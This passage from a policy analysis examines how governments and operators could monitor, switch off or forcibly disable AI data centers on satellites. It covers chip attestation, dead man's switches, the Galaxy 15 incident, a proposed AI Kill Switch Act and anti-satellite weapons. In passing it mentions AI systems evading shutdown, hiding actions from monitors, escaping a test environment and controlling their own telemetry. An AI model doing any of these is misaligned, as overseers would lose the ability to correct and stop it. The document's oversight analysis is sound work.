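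Even on Earth, an inspector standing beside a server can't tell what a model is being asked. But the inspector can attach a meter, copy a disk or question the staff, and a court can order the police to seize the machine.

### Inspection before launch

While a satellite is still in the factory, inspectors could count its chips, check whether the AI can command the thrusters, and install a tamper-resistant power meter. Adding chips after launch requires sending up another spacecraft, so a hardware inventory would stay accurate longer than it would for a computer on the ground, where an operator could bring in more chips the next day.

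In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 ways to monitor and control AI chips, Ansari (2026) rates physical inspection as something governments could do now. However, inspection takes a lot of labor. At its full licensed size, Starmind would need about 550 replacement satellites a day, so inspectors would have to examine a sample and rely on the rest being identical. The Soviet Union proposed a similar approach in 1988, with an international inspectorate that would check payloads for weapons before launch, but governments never created it.

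The greater weakness of inspecting satellites before launch is that their software can change afterwards. Forethought suggests that operators might launch satellites "empty" and send up the model weights over an encrypted link, to protect the weights from theft before launch. Inspectors would then see the computers but not the model. Even if they approved a model on the ground, the operator could replace it in orbit.

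### Reports from the chips

Chips that can produce signed reports of their own state could fill this gap. Nvidia builds a secret key into each H100. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware carries a valid signature, and it can then sign a report of its state. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the report came from a genuine chip and has not been altered. Cloud companies already use this to reassure customers about rented computers.

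A regulator would want to know more, such as which model a satellite was running and whether it had passed a safety test. Ansari thinks this still needs research, because similar systems on other processors have had repeated security failures and the H100's version did not cover jobs spread across several chips. A signed report also identifies software but not what people use it for.

Orbit may make such reports more trustworthy. *SpaceTEE* (Michalevsky, 2017) proposed putting security computers on small satellites because attackers couldn't reach them to tamper with the hardware. The paper was a design study and did not include a flight test. The protection also begins only at launch, so an inspector would first have to check that the right chips were on board.

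Chips can also help prove their location. A ground station sends a random challenge, which the chip signs and returns. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. For a satellite 550 kilometers overhead, the round trip takes at least 3.7 milliseconds. Combined with tracking, this would make it hard for a chip in a warehouse to respond in place of one in orbit. Ansari thinks the method will soon be feasible for chips on Earth. For satellites, stations would have to send the challenges while the satellites pass over them.

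Other hardware-enabled mechanisms would count a chip's calculations or limit what it could do without permission. Some would stop it altogether, which is control more than monitoring. The H100 already has counters for its operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, not to resist a dishonest owner. Ansari found no working prototype of a secure meter and cites an estimate that developing one would take 18 months to four years, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. Operators couldn't add the mechanisms to satellites already in orbit, but they expect to replace their satellites every five years, so a requirement for new launches would reach the whole fleet fairly quickly.

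### Checks on board

A satellite could also check an AI's decisions before carrying them out. *Glass Box at Orbit* (Barma, Sanneboyina and Yadav, 2026) presents a design for such a system on CubeSats, small satellites built from standard 10-centimeter units. Each time the AI proposes an action, the system tests it against six rules on spare power, temperature, battery charge, collision risk, radiation and the AI's confidence in its answer. The system then approves the action, flags it and substitutes a safe one, or blocks it, and keeps a log for people on the ground.

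In the paper's example, the AI plans to search an image for wildfires three minutes before the satellite enters the Earth's shadow. The panels are producing 4.20 watts and the satellite needs 3.70. The search would take another 0.52, leaving the satellite 0.02 watts short, when the rules require half a watt to spare. The system postpones the search by six minutes, supposedly until sunlight returns. The rule works as intended, but the delay looks too short, since a satellite at that altitude usually spends about half an hour in shadow.

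Barma and colleagues used automated logic tools to check that their rules were consistent, but have tested the system only in simulation, for a single satellite. They have shown that software can apply simple physical limits to an AI's requests. The rules protect the satellite but don't restrict what the computing is for, so the system would approve requests from an AI planning a cyberattack as long as the battery was full. A regulator would also need to confirm that the operator hadn't replaced the checker or edited its log, which would again depend on signed reports.

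### The right to visit

The Outer Space Treaty's right of inspection does not cover a machine in orbit, because it applies only on celestial bodies. Article XII, quoted in Smith's legal commentary *Artículo XII*, opens "stations, installations, equipment and space vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies" to representatives of other member states. Visitors must give reasonable notice, and visits are reciprocal, so a government that turns visitors away can expect the same treatment.

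If an American company built a data center on the Moon, China could therefore ask to visit it, though it would need a way to get there. The treaty has no provision on whether an "open" station must let visitors examine its computers. No government has yet used the article. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 has a stronger version that lets inspectors enter stations at any time, and governments have used it regularly since the 1960s.

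A government can inspect a foreign satellite from close by. The United States has operated inspection satellites near geostationary orbit since 2014, and the Outer Space Treaty doesn't forbid approaching another country's satellite with due regard for its safety. An inspection satellite could photograph the solar panels and measure the radiators much better than a telescope on the ground could, but it couldn't detect what the chips were computing.

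### Who sees more and who sees less

Foreign governments would gain the most from a move to orbit. The United States can't send inspectors into a Chinese data center today and may not know that a small one exists. If China put the same chips on satellites, American radars would find them within days, and analysts could estimate their power. The Americans would know no more about the models than before, but they would have a much better idea of how many chips there were. Independent researchers would benefit too, and astronomers could hardly avoid monitoring data center satellites. Jangid, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Orbital Data Centers on the NSF-DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory*, simulated about a million of them and found that they would typically spoil 5 to 10 percent of the pixels in the observatory's images near twilight, even with several measures to reduce the damage.

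With the computers in orbit, the operator's own government could no longer enter the building, attach a meter or seize a server, although it could still demand records and put inspectors in mission control. It is also the government best placed to require inspections and signed reports before launch. If it does, it may know more about computers in orbit than it now knows about most of those on the ground. Otherwise, the third premise will be largely right about what the machines are computing, but still wrong about their location and rough size.

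An operator worried about its own AI couldn't send a technician to examine the machine. On a satellite run by an AI model, like the one China launched in July, the telemetry might pass through the AI the operator was trying to check. Designers can reduce this risk by giving the satellite a separate, simpler computer that reports temperatures, power and position without going through the AI. Radar and telescopes provide another check, since the AI has no control over what they record.

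## Switching off a satellite from the ground

Operators command their satellites every day, and one command can turn off a payload. The other half of the third premise, that nobody could stop a computer in orbit, is therefore wrong in ordinary operation. Stopping the computer is harder when the satellite no longer carries out commands or the operator refuses to send one.

### How a telecommand works

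An operator who wants to turn off a satellite's AI chips picks a command from a list the designers drew up before launch. Software at the control center encodes the command as a short string of data and adds a sequence number and an authentication code. The code is a number calculated from the command and a secret key, and is practically impossible to guess without the key. A ground station then sends the string to the satellite by radio or laser.

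On the satellite, a receiver that is always on passes the string to a decoder. The decoder checks it for transmission errors, recalculates the authentication code with its own copy of the key and compares the result with the code it received. It also checks the sequence number, so that nobody can reuse an old command. If everything matches, the decoder hands the command to the flight computer or, for a few vital commands, operates a switch directly. The direct route lets engineers restart a crashed flight computer. The satellite's telemetry then shows whether the payload is still drawing power.

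The direct route is especially valuable for an orbital data center because, if the decoder can cut power to the AI chips by itself, the command doesn't depend on a model running on those chips. On a satellite whose AI model also issues the instructions, like the one China launched in July, an ordinary command might pass through software that the model manages. Designers can prevent this by keeping the decoder and the power switch separate from that software.

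In the United States, the FCC's *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), a rewrite of the agency's satellite rules, requires licensees to secure their satellite commands against unauthorized use and bars anyone from transmitting to a satellite without permission from its control center. Because of these protections, a government normally needs the operator's cooperation to stop a satellite. Operators must give the FCC either the locations of their command stations or a 24-hour contact at the control center. They must also name someone who is available at any hour and can make decisions about avoiding collisions, but they don't have to name anyone who can stop an AI model.

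### Safe mode and deorbiting

A satellite enters safe mode when its flight computer detects a serious fault, such as a low battery, or when the operator tells it to. It turns off everything it doesn't need to survive, points its solar panels at the Sun and waits for instructions, usually over a slow radio link that works even if the antenna is badly aimed. In an orbital data center, the AI chips would be by far the largest load and should shut down first. Engineers developed safe mode to save satellites, so it is easy to reverse, which makes it a good first response to an alarm that may be false.

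Deorbiting is permanent, but it can be slow. A satellite in a circular orbit at 550 kilometers has to slow down by about 140 meters per second to lower the bottom of its orbit to 50 kilometers, which is inside the atmosphere. With powerful thrusters, it would burn up within about 45 minutes. Starlink satellites and many others have electric thrusters, which push so weakly that the satellites take weeks or months to come down. Their computers could run for most of that time unless someone also turned them off.

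The FCC's rewritten rules remove one possible delay by giving licensees standing permission to transmit during deorbit maneuvers. Licensees previously needed temporary authority, which the agency regularly granted. Satellites in geostationary orbit are too high to bring down, but their operators can disable them permanently where they are. The FCC asks applicants to certify whether their design allows this, including by leaving the batteries permanently discharged.

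### Occasional and constant contact

How quickly an operator can stop a satellite depends on its communication links. A satellite in a near-polar orbit passes within view of a station in the far north, such as Svalbard, on almost every trip around the Earth. Between these ten-minute passes, a command may have to wait up to 85 minutes. If the operator's only station is at a middle latitude, the wait can be around ten hours.

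Relay satellites and inter-satellite links can remove the wait for a satellite to pass over a ground station. A signal sent halfway around the world through a fleet at 550 kilometers travels about 22,000 kilometers, which takes less than a tenth of a second plus a small delay at each satellite. On the ground, a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Distance would add very little to that time in a fleet with constant contact. With one polar station and no relays, an operator could wait almost 150 times those 35 seconds just to send the command.

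Stopping a fleet also requires checking that every satellite has shut down. If 99.9 percent of 100,000 satellites shut down, 100 would still be running, and even one could hold a large model.

A permanent high-speed link lets the operator stop a misbehaving model sooner, but it also gives the model more time to act. A satellite without relay links can still compute between passes over ground stations, but it has almost no way to affect anything else. During those gaps, a model on it can't answer users, attack a computer on Earth or send a copy of itself elsewhere.

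The operator could get most of the benefit by keeping a slow command link always available and putting the AI's traffic on separate, fast links that can be cut without losing the command link. Starmind's radio, which its license restricts to backup and emergency use, might serve as the command link.

### Rules that already require an off switch

Governments have required off switches on satellites for decades, but only for their radio transmitters. The international rule is No. 22.1 of the Radio Regulations of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates the use of radio frequencies. Every satellite must carry devices that can immediately stop its radio emissions by remote command whenever the regulations require it.

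The American rule is less strict about how a satellite is switched off. *Cessation of emissions* (47 CFR 25.207), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires satellites to be capable of "definite cessation of emissions", but this can come from "battery life, timing devices, ground command, etc." The FCC kept this wording in the rewrite it adopted on July 22, 2026, where section 100.202(b) also applies it to earth stations, the antennas on the ground. The rule for amateur radio satellites is stricter. The Code's *Space station* section for amateurs requires that the satellite can be silenced by telecommand whenever the FCC orders it.

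A failed battery does not guarantee that a satellite will stay off. The amateur satellite AMSAT-OSCAR 7, launched in 1974, stopped transmitting in 1981 when its battery failed. It started again in 2002, apparently because a short circuit in the dead battery had opened, which let the solar panels power the radio directly.

None of these rules covers computation, because regulators wrote them to prevent radio interference. An operator could obey them by turning off the radio while the AI chips kept running. The satellite could also keep exchanging data by laser, since the Radio Regulations cover only frequencies below 3,000 gigahertz and communication lasers operate at around 200,000 gigahertz.

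A similar rule for computing could require that the operator be able to cut power to the AI chips by telecommand while keeping control of the satellite. The FCC may lack the authority to impose it, but the Commerce Department could include a shutdown test in the certification its Office of Space Commerce has proposed for missions that existing rules don't clearly cover. The FCC intends to incorporate these certifications into its licenses where it can. But the proposed certification is voluntary, so the companies that most needed the test could decline to take it.

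### What happened to Galaxy 15

Galaxy 15, the satellite that drifted out of Intelsat's control for eight months in 2010, shows how an off switch can fail. Intelsat could normally turn off the satellite's payload from the ground, but on April 5 the satellite stopped responding to commands and sending telemetry. *Build-up of static electricity turned satellite into zombie* (Clark, 2011) reports that a discharge of static electricity probably disrupted its software. The payload kept working and rebroadcast any signal it picked up in its frequency band, so *A Summary of the Galaxy 15 Incident* (Weeden, 2011) compares it to an "open microphone".

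Intelsat couldn't shut the satellite down, so it planned for each flyby of another satellite, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Zombie satellite forces other spacecraft to get out of its way* reported that July. Operators moved satellites and rerouted signals for 15 flybys in all. The damage was small. Interference briefly interrupted data going to the US National Weather Service on December 6. Air traffic in Alaska also lost a navigation service because the satellite providing it had drifted out of position. In *Software Glitch Blamed for Turning Satellite Into Space Zombie*, an Intelsat official put the company's costs at perhaps less than $1 million.

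Intelsat had expected the problem to end much sooner. The satellite aimed itself with spinning wheels that gradually built up momentum, and without regular commands from the ground to reduce it, the wheels would eventually reach their limit and the satellite would lose its aim. *Space Security 2011* (2011) records that Intelsat first predicted this for late July or early August and then repeatedly revised the date. When the battery eventually drained, the loss of power restarted the software, and the satellite began accepting commands again. Weeden says the battery drained on December 23, though Clark dates the reset to December 17.

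Galaxy 15 therefore had an accidental dead man's switch, because it couldn't run forever without help from the ground. The switch took effect almost five months later than Intelsat first expected. Intelsat has since added a deliberate one through software patches that turn off the payload after 21 days without commands. The patches also make the satellite more likely to respond after a static discharge. Clark reports that the company sent them to its other satellites of the same model in October 2010, while Galaxy 15 was still adrift. A 21-day timer would have turned off Galaxy 15's payload around April 26, before the first flyby in May.

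A stop command works only if the transmitter, receiver, decoder and any software between them all work. A timer needs none of these, and a fault that blocks commands will eventually set it off. But a timer that relied on the same software as the command system might fail in the same accident, so a separate circuit is safer. Separation would matter even more on a satellite carrying AI, because an AI might tend to keep itself running, which Galaxy 15 did not. The AI should therefore have no access to the timer.

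The cause of the failure is also relevant to large fleets. Intelsat ruled out solar activity, but an analysis published by the US weather agency NOAA (Denig, 2010) found that a large magnetic disturbance had struck 48 minutes before the failure and sharply increased the particles that charge satellites. Space weather can cause static discharge, so the two explanations are compatible. A storm can affect many satellites at once, and thousands of identical data centers might share the same weakness.

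### Designing a dead man's switch

A satellite with a dead man's switch would power its AI chips only while it kept receiving permission. The permission could be a short message signed with a key held on the ground. Each valid message would restart a timer, and if the timer ran out, a circuit would disconnect the chips. The flight computer, thrusters and radio should stay on, because the satellite still has to avoid collisions and the operator may want to restart the chips.

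The length of the timer limits how long an AI could run after people lost contact with it. Three weeks is reasonable for a television satellite that can only cause interference, but far too long for an AI that might do serious harm in a few hours. But a very short timer would often stop satellites that were working normally.

Suppose an operator sends a satellite a signal once per orbit, about 15 times a day, and each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of failing. If the satellite shuts down after two missed signals in a row, it will do so by mistake about once a month. If it shuts down after four, which means a timer of a little over six hours, a false shutdown will happen about once every 30 years. A fleet of 100,000 such satellites would still have about nine false shutdowns a day, but the operator could restart most of them on the next pass.

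The greater risk is a failure that affects the whole fleet. A cyberattack on the control center could stop every permission message, and resending them from the same building would not help. The operator would need backup control centers, or a timer longer than the longest outage it expected. Forethought estimates that a gigawatt of computing that lasts five years would cost $48.2 billion if launch costs $250 per kilogram. At that price, each day of shutdown would waste about $26 million worth of computing. The cost to hospitals or companies that relied on the computing could be higher.

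Operators could reduce this loss of service by shutting down in stages. After an hour without permission, the satellite might stop its model from communicating with anything except the control center. After a day, it could turn off the chips. An AI cut off for most of that day would be much less dangerous, and a brief fault on the ground would interrupt service for only an hour or two.

Choosing who holds the key is harder than choosing the timer. If only the operator has it, the switch protects against malfunctions and disobedient AI but not against an operator that defies the law. If only the government has it, officials can turn off a company's satellites by withholding permission. Requiring both signatures would let either party stop the fleet alone, while accepting either one would mean that the fleet stops only if both parties withhold theirs.

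One compromise would give keys to three parties, perhaps the operator, a regulator and a court, and require any two of them to sign a shutdown command. No single party could then shut down the satellites or block a shutdown, and the switch would still work if one key were lost. This wouldn't restrain a government that sheltered an operator from other countries, because that government could approve satellites without the switch.

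### Leicht's case for requiring one before launch

Leicht wants governments to require a remote shutdown capability before companies put much AI in orbit. He accepts that American law would still apply to American operators, but thinks legal authority would be a poor substitute for physical access. A government can send troops into a data center on the ground or have the power company cut it off. He thinks its only options in orbit would be to shoot down the satellites or hope that "the legal entity still cares about injunctions".

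He proposes "an ironclad remote oversight and kill switch system" under government control. He suggests the most cautious version would be a dead man's switch, so that a constellation running AI couldn't cut off communications and keep improving itself. Without such a system, a government might hesitate to act on a serious danger because its only remedy was so destructive, or it might destroy valuable satellites over a minor one.

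The government has options beyond Leicht's two. If a company's managers defied an order, the government could take over the control center and have its engineers send the shutdown commands. Leicht discounts the ground stations that exchange data with satellites, because their owners could replace them. A control center is a more useful target, since whoever runs it can command the satellites as well as interrupt their traffic. Taking this route would not require a missile, but the government would need people who understood the system and had access to its keys.

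His argument is much stronger when the satellites no longer respond to anyone's commands. Taking over the control center would then achieve nothing, though a timer on board could still work. The third premise is therefore wrong about an operator that controls its satellites, and mostly wrong about one whose control center the government can take over. It could be right about a fleet that doesn't respond to commands, unless the satellites carry a timer that the AI can't interfere with.

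Such a timer has to be on board before the emergency. Intelsat added one to satellites already in space, but it did this with software and had to wait for Galaxy 15 to start responding to commands again. An independent power switch would have to be installed at the factory. It should be easier to develop than the secure chips proposed for monitoring AI, because it only has to disconnect the power and doesn't need to monitor what the chips are computing.

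Leicht also warns that remote oversight is "tremendously power-concentrating". He wants governments to decide in advance who will control it, so that nobody improvises a system in a crisis and hands it to "an unconstrained executive". He points to the Pentagon and the Commerce Department, which have both recently used existing powers against Anthropic, and thinks whoever oversees launches or satellites could gain similar influence over AI companies.

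A shutdown key would be faster and more powerful than those measures. A president could use it to punish a company for a political dispute, or to deprive a foreign country of AI services it depended on. Splitting the key among several parties would help prevent such abuse. A dead man's switch needs another safeguard, because an official could stop a fleet by withholding permission, without issuing an order that a court could review. The law could require key holders to keep sending permission unless they could show that specified conditions for a shutdown existed.

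### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to shut down their systems. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office presents the bill partly as a response to an OpenAI model's escape from its test environment, and complains that the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" to shut down two Anthropic models.

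The bill would apply to a company that meets three conditions. The company must operate an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, or a product that incorporates one. It must offer the system to others, for example as an online service. It and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. Systems available only for personal, academic or noncommercial use are exempt. The Department of Homeland Security would update the definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after.

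These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all its users or particular accounts, and shut the system down completely. They would have 15 days to report a serious incident. When writing the detailed rules, the department would have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model down or returning to an earlier version, and whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

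The department could order a shutdown after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, in consultation with the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence. Unintended behavior that killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage would qualify. So would interference with a shutdown instruction, an AI hiding its actions from a monitoring system, or a loss of control, which includes an AI gaining unauthorized access to its own weights. Officials could therefore act before anyone was hurt, but they couldn't issue an order just because a model seemed capable of causing a disaster. Lieu's office describes the power more broadly, as covering any system that "can cause catastrophic harm".

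A company that received an order would have to preserve the model weights and telemetry, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. It could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The request would count as refused if the department did not answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Fines would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

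At the end of August, the bill tracker PolicyRisk listed the AI Kill Switch Act as in committee. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The bill does not specify where the hardware must be. Its duties fall on companies, so an American developer would have to be able to shut down a model in orbit just as it would one in Virginia. SpaceX could be covered as both the AI developer and the satellite operator. A satellite company that only rented out chips might not count as operating the AI system. The developer renting them would then need a contract that let it stop the model or required the satellite company to do so. A company that used its model only for its own work would not be covered. The United States would also have little chance of enforcing the law against a Chinese constellation.

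The bill requires companies to have the shutdown capability in advance, which partly answers Leicht's objection that legislation after the fact won't help if nobody can reach the AI. But it doesn't require the capability to work when the normal command system fails. Intelsat could have met a similar requirement on April 4, 2010 and lost the capability the next day. The bill also sets no maximum time for a shutdown, so a company that could reach its satellites only once per orbit might still comply. The department could use its rules to require faster contact, an independent power switch and a timer.

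Checking compliance would be harder in orbit too. The department could still use audits and telemetry to verify a shutdown, but it couldn't inspect the satellite itself. The duty to preserve evidence would also restrict deorbiting. The company would probably have another copy of the weights on Earth, but the operator would have to download any records stored only on the satellite before it burned up.

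The fines might not deter a large operator. The maximum fine of $20 million a day is less than the $26 million a day it costs to build and run a gigawatt of orbital computing. A company earning enough to cover that cost could lose more by shutting down than by paying the fine. The bill's stronger threat is that the Attorney General could ask a federal court for an order, and managers who disobeyed it could go to jail for contempt.

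## Disabling satellites by force

If a constellation ignores commands and has no working timer, people can shut it off only by interfering with it from outside. Governments have spent decades developing ways to do this. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) covers 13 countries that are working on them. According to Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026), the United States, Russia and China have the most significant arsenals. The foundation finds that in current wars, governments have used only methods that leave the satellites intact.

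### Cutting the links

An attacker could seize or bomb a constellation's ground stations within hours. But the satellites could use inter-satellite links to reach stations elsewhere, so the attacker would have to disable nearly all the stations, probably in several countries. Even then, the chips on the satellites would keep running, although a model with no connection to Earth could do little harm. Bombing the stations would also destroy antennas that the operator might need to regain control. Attacking ground stations makes most sense when the operator defies its government but its satellites have a dead man's switch that shuts them down if they lose contact.

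Jamming drowns out a radio signal with noise. It works immediately and does no lasting damage, though it can disrupt other users of the same frequencies. Forethought recounts that SpaceX largely overcame Russian jamming of Starlink in Ukraine in 2022 with software that switched frequencies. In 2026 Iran combined jamming with false GPS signals, and Starlink users there lost more than 80 percent of their data packets. SpaceX cut the loss to about 10 percent in some areas but never fully restored the service. *The Counterspace Surge* (Samson and Brett, 2026) reports that Iran briefly cut its own population off from the internet this way during protests that January.

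These methods would be much less effective against an orbital data center that communicates by laser, because a radio jammer does not affect a laser beam. The jammer would mainly block the backup radio, which the operator would need in an emergency.

### Other spacecraft and directed energy

A spacecraft can approach another and move or damage it. Secure World Foundation's *Global Counterspace Capabilities* (2025) reports that the Chinese satellite SJ-21 docked with a navigation satellite near geostationary orbit around the start of 2022 and towed it to a much higher orbit. According to The Washington Times (2026), a US commission says China has a fleet of robotic satellites that can capture and destroy other satellites without creating debris.

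Using another spacecraft to disable a satellite could stop it completely without harming anything else, but it is slow. Secure World Foundation estimates that a satellite's owner would probably have at least hours of warning of a deliberate collision in low orbit, unless the attacker was already in a very similar orbit. In CSIS's panel discussion *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026), the analyst Clayton Swope describes four Russian satellites that had just moved into the same orbital plane as a satellite belonging to ICEYE. ICEYE is a Finnish company that supplies radar images to Ukraine. Swope considered the move threatening because a spacecraft already in its target's plane needs little fuel to reach it.

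Data centers in the same dawn-dusk orbit would fly in nearly the same plane, so one attacking spacecraft could visit many of them in turn. But at one a week, disabling 10,000 would take 192 years, or almost two years with a hundred such spacecraft.

Directed-energy weapons use lasers or microwaves. A laser on the ground can dazzle a satellite's camera within seconds, and France is developing one. It would be useful against a spy satellite but would hardly affect a data center in orbit. High-power microwaves would be more useful against a data center because they could disable its electronics without breaking up the satellite. Forethought cites a US intelligence assessment that China is pursuing such weapons, but no government has publicly shown one disabling a satellite in orbit.

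A satellite with dead electronics can't maneuver to avoid collisions. Disabling thousands of orbital data centers with microwaves would create no immediate debris, but it would leave thousands of large objects drifting through busy orbits.

### Missiles and the debris they leave

A missile from the ground can hit a satellite in low orbit within about ten minutes of launch, if the satellite passes within range. The satellite breaks up, and most of the pieces stay in orbit, at least for a time. Secure World Foundation's 2025 report gives debris figures for the five tests in which a missile launched from the ground, a ship or an aircraft destroyed a satellite. The figures include only pieces large enough to track, generally those over 10 centimeters.

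| Test | Altitude | Tracked fragments | Still in orbit in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1985 | 530 km | 285 | 0 |
| China, 2007 | 880 km | 3,533 | 2,535 |
| United States, 2008 | 220 km | 175 | 0 |
| India, 2019 | 300 km | 130 | 0 |
| Russia, 2021 | 470 km | 1,807 | 12 |

A test's altitude largely determines how long its debris lasts. In April 2025, fragments from the Chinese test still made up almost 19 percent of all tracked debris, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2025) reports that this test and the accidental Iridium–Kosmos collision of 2009 together more than doubled the number of cataloged objects below 1,000 kilometers.

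Russia's fragments came down much faster, partly because strong solar activity expanded the upper atmosphere. But while in orbit they caused surges of close approaches to working satellites, sometimes tens of thousands in a week, according to eoPortal's *Orbital Debris*. The surges happened when the debris met satellites in sun-synchronous orbits almost head-on. A similar test could therefore endanger orbital data centers in dawn-dusk orbits, which are sun-synchronous, even if nobody aimed at them.

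The greater danger is a cascade, often called Kessler syndrome, in which fragments from one collision hit other satellites and create more fragments. Any two objects whose paths cross can collide, so doubling the number of objects at a given altitude roughly quadruples the number of collisions. A cascade would probably develop over years or decades, so atmospheric drag would limit it much more at 500 kilometers than at 1,000.

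Shooting down a whole orbital data center would create far more debris than any test. If 10,000 satellites each broke into 1,807 tracked pieces, as Russia's target did, the total would be about 18 million. According to the foundation's 2026 count, all anti-satellite tests so far have produced 6,904 cataloged pieces. A 100-kilowatt satellite would weigh about 4.1 tonnes, roughly twice as much as the Russian target, so it might break into more pieces.

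In April 2022, five months after the Russian test, the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. That December, 155 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution calling on others to do the same. Russia and China voted against it, and India abstained. More than 30 other governments have since joined the pledge. The pledge covers only tests, so these governments may still own the missiles and use them in a war. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* reports that UN members remain divided over which weapons to regulate and how to verify a ban.

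### A nuclear burst

A single nuclear explosion in space could disable thousands of satellites. In 1962 an American test called Starfish Prime, 400 kilometers above the Pacific, filled part of low orbit with radiation trapped by the Earth's magnetic field. About a third of the satellites then in low orbit failed over the following months.

Satellites close to an explosion could fail at once, while others would deteriorate as their radiation dose built up. Forethought expects a shielded chip at 550 kilometers to receive about 150 rads a year. In tests, Google's chip first showed memory irregularities at 2,000 rads and had no permanent failures up to 15,000. If an explosion raised that yearly dose a hundredfold, the chip would reach 2,000 rads in about seven weeks and 15,000 in a year. An AI could therefore keep running for some time after the attack.

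A nuclear explosion in orbit would damage every country's satellites, including the attacker's, and endanger astronauts. Forethought calls it "the orbital equivalent of salting the earth". The Outer Space Treaty forbids stationing nuclear weapons in orbit, but Secure World Foundation's *2025 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* describes Russian work on a nuclear anti-satellite weapon.

### What it would cost to destroy a constellation

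Suppose a one-gigawatt data center consists of 10,000 satellites of 100 kilowatts each. If an interceptor costs $10 million and never misses, destroying them all costs $100 billion. If launch costs $100 per kilogram, building the system costs about $35 billion, or $3.5 million per satellite. The attacker spends almost three times as much as the defender loses. Forethought puts the price of an interceptor higher, at tens of millions of dollars. At $30 million each, the attack would cost $300 billion.

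An attack costs less than the damage it does only if

I < q × c × P

where I is the price of an interceptor, q the chance that it hits, c the cost of the data center per kilowatt ($35,000 here) and P the power of one satellite in kilowatts. With $10 million interceptors that always hit, the attacker comes out ahead if each satellite has more than 286 kilowatts. If one interceptor in five misses, the threshold rises to 357.

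| Power of each satellite | Satellites per gigawatt | Interceptors at $10 million each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kilowatts | 10,000 | $100 billion |
| 175 kilowatts (Starmind) | 5,714 | $57 billion |
| 1 megawatt | 1,000 | $10 billion |
| 40 megawatts (Starcloud module) | 25 | $250 million |

Large satellites are therefore much easier to attack. Starcloud's plan to dock its modules together would make an attack even easier, because one hit might disable several of them.

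Tight clusters have a similar weakness. In Google's example, neighboring satellites are 100 to 200 meters apart. If fragments flew out evenly in all directions, a satellite with 400 square meters of panels, 150 meters from the explosion, would be hit by about one in 700 of them. In a breakup like Russia's, with 1,807 tracked pieces, two or three of those would hit it, along with many smaller ones. A few missiles might therefore destroy a whole cluster.

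Cheaper weapons would also change the result. Against 100-kilowatt satellites, the attacker breaks even at $3.5 million per interceptor. The mass production and cheap launch that make orbital computing affordable could do the same for weapons in orbit. Samson and Brett report that the United States has awarded at least one contract for prototype space-based interceptors. A $100 million spacecraft that could disable 50 satellites before running out of fuel would cost only $2 million per target, or $20 billion for the whole constellation.

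A government that feared a catastrophe might gladly spend $100 billion on 10,000 interceptors, but obtaining that many would be harder. The United States has only 44 of the large interceptors that protect it from intercontinental missiles. Using a million interceptors against Starmind at its full licensed size would cost $10 trillion.

### Whether space favors the attacker

Leicht thinks attackers have the advantage in space, because nobody can hide a data center there or put it in a bunker. He considers this fortunate because if one country began a reckless attempt to build superintelligence in orbit, others would need a way to stop it, and their ability to do so might deter the attempt. He would therefore consider building large numbers of anti-satellite weapons if he were sure that AI computing was moving to space.

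He worries that a country with a large lead in launches could put up satellites faster than its rivals could build weapons to shoot them down. Using those weapons might then leave so much debris that the rivals couldn't launch their own satellites. But he thinks the threat of a debris cascade would still be an effective deterrent, since the country with the most satellites would lose the most. He concedes that the weapons are "imprecise, escalatory, and sometimes suicidal", and that building them might ruin the market for orbital computing by making satellites very hard to insure.

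Forethought agrees that single satellites are easy to find and destroy but thinks a large constellation may favor its defender. An attacking spacecraft has to maneuver to each target, while the defender can launch replacements in batches. One Starship could carry about 36 satellites of 100 kilowatts each, and the attacker would then need 36 more interceptors. Forethought says the balance also depends on how much an attacker is willing to invest in these weapons.

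The two disagree mainly because they have different attackers in mind. Forethought's comparison fits a country such as China or the United States, which depends on its own satellites and would want orbit to remain usable. For that country, destroying a constellation one satellite at a time looks too slow and expensive. Leicht's argument is stronger for a country with few satellites to lose. Such a country could ruin an orbit without hitting every satellite, and replacements launched into the debris might not last long. But its threat to do this would be believable only if other governments thought it would accept the retaliation.

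### Deterring a reckless AI project

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a broader version of this deterrence in 2025, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They expect that any great power would try to stop a rival from building an AI that gave it permanent dominance. Each would threaten to sabotage the other's project, and if both believed the threat, neither would start one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and model poisoning to destroying data centers or chip supply chains. Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that capable governments would probably make such threats anyway, and that the right measures could make the situation stable.

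Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that the rules of engagement would be far less clear than for nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes the related objection that a government can't see when a rival's project has become dangerous enough to attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies the assumption underlying this dispute, that outsiders can recognize a dangerous level of progress and stop it before anyone builds an AI smarter than people.

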